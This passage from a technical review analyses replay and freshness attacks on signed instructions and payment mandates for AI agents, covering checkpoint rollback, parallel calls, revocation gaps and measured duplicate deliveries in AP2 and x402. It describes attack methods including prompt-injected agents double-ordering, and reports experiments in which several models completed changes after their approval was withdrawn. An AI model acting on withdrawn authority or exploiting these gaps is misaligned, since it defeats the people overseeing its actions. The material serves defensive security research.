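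They also protect the agent's *context*, its stored conversation and results. Each context belongs to one user or agent and has a sequence number. A signed call to a tool includes the current number, and the software in front of the tool rejects the call if the two differ. When the tool returns a result, the number rises by one and the system computes a new hash:

H(n+1) = SHA-256(H(n) ‖ signature on the call ‖ result)

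Here ‖ means joining the data end to end. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. If the agent signs a payment when the context is at number 7, the context moves to 8 after the payment, and a copy of the call with number 7 fails. The signature also covers the context's identifier, to prevent reuse in another session, and the system rejects calls that are too old.

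The sequence check does not handle parallel calls well. Suppose an agent at number 7 requests a stock level and a price at the same time. Both calls contain 7. If the stock query finishes first, the context moves to 8 and the software rejects the legitimate price query. If the software checks both calls before either finishes, both pass, but so would two copies of a payment. As Rajagopalan and Rao describe it, the number rises only after the tool returns its result, so if a transfer takes 20 seconds, a copy can pass the sequence check during that time. Raising the number in the same step as the check would close this gap, but legitimate parallel calls would then need separate contexts, or the agent would have to sign the rejected ones again.

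Restoring an earlier state causes a different failure. Many agent frameworks let users recover from an error by returning an agent to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. If this takes the context from number 12 back to 7, copies of old calls with number 7 match again. The hash chain doesn't reveal the rollback, because the first part of a valid chain is itself valid. Unless the system keeps the latest number and hash somewhere that a restore doesn't affect, only the age limit still protects against these copies.

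In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack. An employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to use the approval on a different customer. When the service checked only the approval's signature, both attempts succeeded. When it kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The experiment was tiny, but the result follows from the design.

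Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in their evaluation and raised no false alarms, but only three of the 24 attack variants were replays. In the paper's detailed descriptions, these three reuse a call, a prompt and a proof that an earlier step was complete. None involves parallel calls or a restored context. The paper also attributes its protection against replay to a theorem, but that theorem limits how many times an agent can derive one prompt from another.

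The paper's printed procedure for checking a call verifies the signature and the policies, then runs the tool. It omits the sequence and time checks, so a developer who followed it exactly would build a system that accepts replays. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends, and so has a commercial interest in the result.

*A2AS* offers less, because its prompt hashes can show that a prompt has changed, but the framework describes no nonce, expiry time or record of earlier use. In its examples, the request "Review all of my emails for a weekly report" has the same hash, 7c3d0c6d, each time. A user might make that request every Monday, and the hash would not distinguish a new request from a copy of last week's. A developer could include a timestamp or nonce in the hashed metadata, but software would still have to check it.

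### When the same words mean something else

Suppose an engineer signs the instruction "Install the latest version of the billing service on the current host" in March. The latest version is 4.2, which the engineer has tested, and the current host is a test machine. By September, the latest version is 5.0, which nobody at the company has tested, and the agent is running on a production server. An attacker who replays the instruction then can make the agent install 5.0 on that server, because the words have not changed and the signature is still valid.

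Replaying a signed instruction to install the "latest" version of a program on "the current host" can install a version that did not exist when the engineer signed. A rollback attack on software updates does the reverse, using an old signature to install old software. To prevent the replay from installing a newer version or running on a different machine, the signing service can replace "latest" with an exact version and the program's hash, and "the current host" with a machine identifier, before the engineer signs.

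Ordinary commands can also change meaning between approval and execution, as happened in five of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories. In one, OpenClaw still accepted a user's approval to run a script after someone had rewritten the script. In others, the command's name came to refer to a different program, or a link to a directory pointed somewhere else. Approving an exact version helps only if the software uses that version. In an advisory for Claude Code, the user approved a plugin at a specific commit (a fixed version of its code), but the software fetched the newest code from a branch with the same name.

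Language models make such changes harder to find. A programmer can list the files and variables that a command uses, but "pay the usual supplier" may depend on the agent's memory, on documents it retrieves, or on how the model interprets "usual". The organisation may have replaced the model since the signer wrote the text. A signing service could flag obvious words such as "latest" and "current", but it can't reliably find every phrase whose meaning depends on circumstances.

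The same text can also lead to different actions when nothing around it has changed. Zheng and colleagues point out that small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even when its *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In their experiment, an agent paid a simulated bank and then returned to a checkpoint from before the payment. In all ten trials, the agent paid again. The bank missed the duplicate because it checked reference numbers, and the agent had generated a new one.

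An attacker can exploit this variation by replaying a directive until the agent makes a harmful choice. If the agent does so with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful run in *n* replays is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes a particular mistake in 2 percent of runs, an attacker who replays the directive 100 times has an 87 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A signer who tested the directive only a few times would probably not have seen it.

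### Signing the text or authorising each action

Because a signed text does not determine what the agent will do, some designs authorise the resulting actions instead. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, do this for agents that can reach the same system through a graphical interface, a command line or a programming interface. An action goes through two stages:

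1. The agent proposes an action, such as giving a colleague read access to a file store. If policy allows it, the system issues a ticket bound to the agent, task, request, interface, exact effect and current state, and to the actions already taken.
2. Just before the change, the system compares all of these with the present situation. If they still match, it uses up the ticket and makes the change in one step.

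A ticket for the graphical interface doesn't work on the command line, because the two may have different default settings. If the agent tries it there, the system cancels the ticket and the agent must request another. The system also derives a key from the task and request identifiers, so two tickets for the same request cannot both take effect. All 168 tests of this last stage in the reference implementation gave the expected result. The tests used a model with 60 registered routes to an effect, and the system would not check an unregistered route.

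This approach removes most of the ambiguity about "latest", since the ticket names the actual program and machine, but it doesn't show that the original instruction was fresh. If an attacker replays the engineer's directive, the agent proposes a new action and gets a new ticket, just as a replayed enrollment directive produces a fresh certificate request. The key stops the repeat only if the second run has the same task and request identifiers. If the software creates new identifiers whenever an agent starts, the replay passes every check. The task identifier must therefore come from the signed directive.

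Software that checks each action must be able to reach the current policy and state, so an isolated agent loses some of the independence it gains from verifying signatures offline. The signer of a single payment instruction can specify the exact amount, account and invoice number, so authorising the text is nearly the same as authorising the action. But nobody can list in advance every action needed to "fix the outage". An organisation would need to sign that instruction to establish who ordered the work, and authorise each important action separately to control what the agent does.

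### Authority withdrawn while a task is running

An instruction can be fresh when the agent starts a task and out of date before it finishes. Suppose an agent needs three hours to move customer accounts to a new billing system, and the signer finds an error after one hour. The verifier checked the instruction at the start and has no further role.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop by themselves. Five models carried out tasks under a written rule that they could make a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority:

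| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filters blocked some requests. The agents are not entirely to blame for the results in the first column, since in 22 of the 36 runs they could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, their ordinary tools would have revealed it, and GPT still went ahead in eight of them. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice can arrive too late. Most of Qwen's failures in the notice column occurred because it sent the change before a notice could reach it.

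Checking the system's version does not detect withdrawn approval either, because revoking an approval does not change the system. In a second experiment, agents fixed software bugs and then published the code, while the researcher revoked their permission to publish without telling them. With only a version check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs. When the publishing service also checked the permission at the time of publication, it blocked every attempt in 12 runs. In 11 of these, the agent then published to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

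The service that makes the change must therefore learn of the withdrawal. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it to four gateways that controlled access to tools. Both receivers acknowledged and stored it, but the researchers blocked one from reaching its gateways. Of 225 later calls, 112 still took effect, exactly the number the researchers had assigned to the blocked gateways. The proportion therefore reflects the set-up and does not estimate how often this happens. The experiment shows that half the gateways can continue to act on the old authority even after both receivers have genuinely acknowledged the revocation.

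Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own actions. The gateways refused all 31 later calls when the revocation reached them, but allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 changes, when it did not. The researchers conclude that an organisation should treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate monitoring has found no further effects during a set period.

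Stopping everything the agent has started may cancel too much. Zhu and Wang's earlier work on revocation describes a worker program that two authorities share. If one withdraws, shutting down the worker also stops the other's legitimate tasks, but leaving it running could let the withdrawn task continue under the wrong authority. Their protocol records which authority supports each piece of work, and lets work continue only if it has enough support without the one that withdrew. If a service cannot report whether it still has old work pending, the protocol reports the result as "indeterminate" rather than assuming the work has stopped.

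Even a careful design can leave a delay between approval and action, because the approval service and the system being changed are often separate. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact change, and the service making the change can accept it without checking back. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the change can occur up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, an agent could still make the change almost 12 seconds after the signer withdrew authority for it.

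## Replay measured in agent payment protocols

The best measurements of replay against AI agents come from payments, because researchers can count its effects there. If a customer pays once and a seller delivers five times, four deliveries were unpaid. Researchers can't count the effects of replaying a directive to "fix the outage" in the same way, because a second run may repeat the work, do something different or find nothing left to do.

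A signed payment is also easier for ordinary code to check, because it has separate fields for the amount, currency and recipient that a program can compare with the order. The directive "transfer 1728 dollars to account 25519" contains similar information, but a language model has to interpret the sentence and choose the steps. Payments usually pass through a bank, card network or blockchain that keeps its own record of completed transfers, whereas a firewall keeps no record of which directives have already opened a port.

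### The eBay simulation

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an agent buy things for a user who may not be present. The user approves a *mandate*, a signed authorisation to buy or pay, and the agent presents it to the merchant and the companies that handle the payment. Lan and colleagues argued that AP2 gave mandates signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to check whether an agent had already used a mandate.

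A verifier written in Python sits between simulated agents and a mock merchant and checks each mandate's signature, age, context and nonce, in that order. For the context check, the mandate contains a signed hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope, and the verifier recomputes the hash from the incoming request. For the nonce check, it looks up and inserts the nonce in one indivisible step.

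The researchers compared this verifier with a baseline that checks only signatures and expiry dates, and with two versions that each add one of the other checks:

| Verifier | Mandate sent again to the same merchant for the same task | Mandate sent to a different merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts | Accepts |
| With the context check | Accepts | Refuses |
| With the nonce check | Refuses | Accepts |
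| With both checks | Refuses | Refuses |

The baseline stopped 0 percent of the attacks and the full verifier stopped 100 percent. A verifier with one list of nonces should refuse any mandate it has already accepted, wherever the copy is sent, so the redirected mandates in the third row were presumably unused and not on its list. The test system's directive would also be missing from the list if an attacker delivered it to the live database first.

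At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce 1 and the context 0.2. In a system that already verifies signatures, the nonce and context checks would therefore add only about 1.2 milliseconds to each request.

### What the simulation leaves open

Both headline percentages follow from the design. The baseline has no check that could detect a repeat, and the full verifier refuses every repeated nonce if its storage works correctly, as Lan and colleagues explicitly assume. The experiment shows that the software works as intended and how long it takes. It didn't measure how often replay happens in real shops or test what the verifier does when its storage fails.

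Lan and colleagues also report no false positives, but they count a scheduler's excessive retries as replay. If a customer's software lost a reply and retried, the verifier would refuse the retry because it doesn't store the result of the first attempt.

A longer window needs more memory for its list of nonces, but the storage test was too short to show this. The researchers tried windows of 5, 30, 60 and 300 seconds at 10,000 requests a second. The list stopped growing at about 12 megabytes, and they concluded that its size depends on peak concurrency. However, each run lasted only ten seconds, so it could produce at most 100,000 nonces, however long the window was. In continuous use at that rate, a 60-second window holds 600,000 nonces and a 300-second window holds 3 million. If 100,000 entries take 12 megabytes, these lists take about 72 and 360 megabytes. An ordinary server can hold that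 much, so the design remains practical.

A more serious problem is that the published algorithm accepts mandates dated in the future. It rejects a mandate whose age exceeds the window but not one whose age is negative, and it deletes each nonce one window after first use. Suppose the window is 60 seconds, as in the paper, and a mandate dated 13:00 arrives at 12:00. The verifier accepts it, deletes the nonce at 12:01, and then accepts a copy as new. This can repeat every minute until the mandate expires at 13:01, so one mandate could authorise about 61 payments.

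Even an honest signer whose clock runs five seconds fast, about the difference Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating, leaves a gap of up to five seconds. Under the retention rule for nonces, a verifier with a 60-second window that accepts mandates dated up to five seconds ahead must keep each nonce for at least 65 seconds. Under the paper's algorithm, a slow verifier clock makes mandates look newer, so the verifier accepts old ones for longer. Lan and colleagues mistakenly warn that it would reject valid mandates.

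The context check has a smaller weakness if developers join the identifiers without separators, because task 12 with agent 3 produces the same text as task 1 with agent 23.

### How AP2 version 0.2 binds a mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A *checkout mandate* authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* authorises the payment and goes to the payment processor and the *credential provider*, the service that holds the user's payment methods. A mandate of either type is closed if it covers one exact purchase, and open if it sets limits within which the agent may choose.

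When the user is absent, a purchase works like this:

1. The user signs open mandates that contain the limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, and the agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs a description of the exact order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that order and a hash of the open mandate.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token.
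5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

The merchant must compare the hash in the mandate with the hash of its latest version of the order. The payment mandate also names the merchant receiving the money. A stolen payment mandate therefore does not work for an unrelated order. The eBay baseline checked neither the hash nor the merchant's name, so its 0 percent score against redirected mandates does not apply to merchants that follow version 0.2.

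It is less clear whether AP2 prevents a mandate from being used twice. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the example closed mandates contain a nonce, a creation time and an intended recipient. The recipient is a role, "merchant" or "credential-provider", so if real mandates used the same values, every merchant or provider would match. AP2's own verification rules do not mention the nonce or the recipient. The first step refers the verifier to a separate specification, Delegate SD-JWT, and the other steps compare the closed mandate with the open one and its limits. Delegate SD-JWT therefore determines whether a verifier must refuse a repeated nonce.

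Creation and expiry times are optional. AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In the examples, open mandates last one hour, and closed mandates have no expiry time of their own.

### When the agent has to police itself

AP2 assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and tells them to treat every agent as a potential attacker. Yet it makes the agent responsible for not reusing an open mandate. The agent must not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

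Suppose a user authorises one pair of shoes for up to 200 dollars from either of two shops. An attacker takes control of the agent through a hidden instruction on a web page, and the agent orders a pair from each shop. It signs a separate closed mandate with a new nonce for each order, so a verifier that checks only for repeated nonces accepts both. Each shop receives one order within the user's limits and has no record of the other order.

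The credential provider is better placed to catch the second purchase, because both payment mandates pass through it. To do so, it has to record the identifier or hash of the *open* mandate, which is the same both times. AP2 already expects similar records for recurring payments. If a user approves twelve monthly payments, whoever checks that limit must count earlier payments for up to a year. If credential providers counted payments under every open mandate this way, with a default limit of one, they could stop the second purchase of shoes.

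AP2 also suggests that the developer keep the agent's signing key in ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. The language model can then request a second signature but cannot produce one. This works if the code keeps its own record of open mandates and the model can't alter the receipts. However, a merchant cannot tell from a signature whether the developer built the agent this way.

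The receipt rule can also leave a purchase unresolved when a reply is lost. If the first merchant's receipt never arrives, the agent must not try another shop, even if the first order failed. This is the right choice for a one-time purchase, but somebody has to ask the merchant whether the order went through.

### One payment, many deliveries

x402 is a protocol for small payments on the web, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been dormant until then. By May 2026, according to Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, it had handled about 130 million transactions.

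To get a weather forecast, for example, an agent sends a request and receives a 402 reply with a price. The agent signs a transfer of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server uses a service called a *facilitator* to check the payment and submit it to a blockchain.

The signed payment contains a nonce, and the currency's program on the blockchain rejects a second transfer with the same nonce, so the customer pays only once however many copies arrive. But the web server controls delivery of the forecast separately. If two copies arrive before the transfer goes through, the facilitator finds the nonce unused both times, and the server may deliver the forecast twice for one payment. The same race occurs when a verifier looks up a nonce in one step and inserts it in another, except that here the two steps happen in different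 systems.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, measured the effect on a local blockchain. They sent copies of one payment to several kinds of server software and counted the deliveries:

| Server software | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server with no record of payments | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Test server that records payment identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
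| Third-party Python software | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Third-party Rust software, delivering before settlement | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| The same Rust software, settling before delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a record, every copy produced a delivery. The zeros in the second row probably count only duplicate deliveries, while the other rows count every delivery. According to the table's caption, each number counts all deliveries for one payment, so a zero would mean that the honest customer got nothing. The text reports only that the duplicate deliveries disappeared. By the caption's definition, a server that delivers once and refuses the copies should score 1, like the Rust software in its safer mode.

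The researchers also examined the code of three software kits for x402: Coinbase's own in TypeScript and the two in the table. All three checked the payment's date. None recorded payment identifiers, but the Rust software's safer mode protected it by settling the payment first. The Python software sent its full response before trying to settle, and ignored any later failure. A date check alone could not have prevented the duplicates, because all the copies arrived within the permitted time.

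Li and colleagues then tested a live server that used Base Sepolia, a test network whose money has no real value. They sent 1,000 concurrent requests with the same payment of a tenth of a cent. In the most successful round, the server delivered 248 times for one transfer. The researchers inferred the number of transfers from the change in an account balance, which could miss any that went through later. Even so, the round shows that the failure can happen outside the laboratory.

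### Checking the proposed remedy

Li and colleagues propose that a server record each payment before it delivers anything. They prove that this prevents replay if the server does three things:

- It claims the payment and the resource together in one indivisible step.
- It keeps that claim for a set time, *TTL*.
- It refuses payments dated more than *W* before or after the time on its own clock, where *W* is less than *TTL*.

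The theorem is correct, but it covers only the period while the claim exists. The proof also includes an argument that the date check prevents replays after the server deletes the claim. That argument assumes that a payment arrives at about the time of its date, but the rule allows dates up to *W* in the future.

Suppose *W* is 300 seconds and *TTL* is 360. At 12:00 the server accepts a payment dated 12:05. It deletes the claim at 12:06, but the payment passes the date check until 12:10, so a copy can succeed for four minutes. To close the gap, the server must keep the claim for at least 2*W*, or 600 seconds. This is the same retention rule as for nonces, with equal limits in both directions. A server that waits for settlement before it delivers is further protected, because the blockchain still rejects the used nonce after the server deletes its claim.

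If the server claims the payment and the resource as a pair, a customer who submits the same payment for a forecast and then for a map creates two different claims and may receive both. Li and colleagues therefore require the server to check first that the signed payment names the requested resource. Recording only the payment identifier would also stop the second delivery.

A claim made by the server cannot protect a payment that someone else uses first. Li and colleagues copied a payment from a request on the test network and submitted it directly to the blockchain. The payment went through and used up the nonce. When the server later tried to settle the original request, the blockchain rejected it, and the server did not deliver what the customer had paid for. The researchers propose that the customer's signature name the facilitator and that the program on the blockchain accept the payment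 only from that facilitator.

### Paying for one resource and receiving another

Ling and colleagues found that an x402 payment signature covers the merchant, amount, nonce and expiry but not the resource being bought. In a controlled test, they signed a payment for one resource and used it to get another at the same price, which worked in all 100 rounds.

Coinbase's four official software kits, for TypeScript, Python, Java and Go, all lacked a reliable check that a payment was for the requested item. The Java kit compared the item with a name in the payment message, but the signature did not cover that name. Anyone could change the name to match the item, and the signature would still be valid.

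The merchant still receives the correct amount, so the financial loss is limited. The substitution does more damage when equally priced items have different rules. For example, a customer might pay for a public item and receive one restricted to approved users.

Ling and colleagues also surveyed a public directory of 24,875 x402 resources in June 2026. Of its 915 merchants, 99.6 percent offered only the payment scheme whose signature omits the item. Of the 868 hosts, 331 listed several resources at the same price. The researchers read the directory's descriptions and did not try the attack on other people's servers, so these numbers measure how common the conditions are, not how many merchants an attacker could exploit.

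To test for duplicate deliveries, the researchers used real money, Coinbase's official facilitator and their own merchant server. They ran 50 rounds of 20 concurrent requests, all with the same payment. In three rounds (6 percent), the server delivered twice for one transfer. It never delivered more than twice. With so few affected rounds, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent.

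These results are much less severe than the 248 deliveries, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues sent 50 times as many requests at once, to a different server. They reported their strongest round, while Ling and colleagues reported how many of their 50 rounds had any duplicate. A merchant cannot tell from either result how often its own server would fail.

### Payments with a spending limit

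x402 also has a scheme for services whose price is unknown in advance, such as text from a language model. The customer signs a maximum amount, and the merchant takes the actual cost afterwards. The individual charges have no nonces, so the authorisation works repeatedly until the money runs out.

Ling and colleagues tested this on a service built with software from Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain tools. They authorised one cent and sent 50 requests at once. The server checked each request against the balance from before any of the charges, so it found enough money each time and answered all 50, producing text worth about 4.7 cents. Only four payments went through, totalling about a tenth of a cent, so almost 98 percent of the work was unpaid.

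The researchers also reused one authorisation in sequence. At one cent per call, someone who copies an authorisation for one dollar could make up to 99 calls that the customer never approved. They reproduced this in all ten trials. A nonce for the whole authorisation would stop the unwanted calls but also the legitimate ones. The customer could instead sign each call separately, and the merchant could reserve the call's highest possible cost before starting work.

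### Reports to vendors and fixes

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues sent Coinbase three reports, one about payments that do not name the resource.

In March 2026, developers of the open-source x402 software added a temporary record of payments on Solana, one of the blockchains it supports. The software uses this record to detect repeated payments for 120 seconds while a transfer is in progress. Ling and colleagues call this a partial mitigation because it does not cover payments on Base, the network they tested. Restarting the software also erases the record, which is kept only in memory.

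The problem has also appeared outside planned experiments. Ling and colleagues cite a report to the developers in which four of five concurrent requests received the same proof of payment. They propose that the facilitator let only the first request with a given nonce proceed to settlement and delivery, and keep the nonce locked until the blockchain confirms the transfer. They also propose adding a hash of the complete web request to the signed payment, which would prevent substitution.

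They built several of their defences and reported no successful attack in 500 trials. From this they calculated that an attack has at most a 0.6 percent chance of success. But the calculation counts 100 normal queries as attack trials. The experiment also left out resource substitution, because preventing it requires a change to the signed payment.

### What carries over to signed directives

The percentages in these studies can't be applied to directives, because they depend on how many copies arrive together and how long a particular blockchain takes to confirm a transfer. But directives can be replayed for the same reasons, some of which could do more harm when an agent is acting on a natural-language instruction.

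In x402, the merchant loses even when the blockchain's nonce check works, because the check doesn't cover delivery. An agent's actions can have the same problem. Suppose the software attaches an idempotency key to the transfer of 1728 dollars, so the bank pays only once. If the contractor's copy of the instruction starts a second agent, that agent might still enter another payment in the accounts or send the supplier another confirmation. The bank cannot prevent either, so the verifier must refuse the copy before the second agent starts. The verifier must also record the original before the first agent starts, because an agent may work for hours, whereas an x402 transfer usually settles in seconds.

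A developer could easily repeat the Java kit's mistake in a directive system, for example by storing the intended agent's name in a separate settings file beside the signed text, where anyone with write access to the directory could change it.

Directives such as "buy cloud storage as needed, up to 1,000 dollars this month" resemble payments with a spending limit. A single-use record is too strict for them, because the person giving the directive wants several purchases. Checking the remaining budget before each purchase is too weak, because several agents can read the same balance at once. The software has to subtract the highest possible cost from the budget before an agent buys anything and return the unused part afterwards. The AP2 example of the two shops shows why the software should not leave this to the agent, which could ignore the limit after a prompt injection.

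x402 also provides a warning about stored results. Li and colleagues put nginx, a common web server that can save responses, in front of a paid service. With caching on and no instruction against storing paid responses, nginx gave the paid content to all 1,000 later requests that had not paid. When the service marked its responses as private, none of the 1,000 received it. A verifier that answers retries with a stored result needs the same care.

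A replay may also not appear in the most trustworthy record. Ling and colleagues found no duplicate nonces on the blockchain, because the blockchain rejects the second transfer and does not record the second delivery. An auditor who checks only the company's bank statements would likewise miss a replay if the bank refused the second payment but the agent's other actions succeeded.
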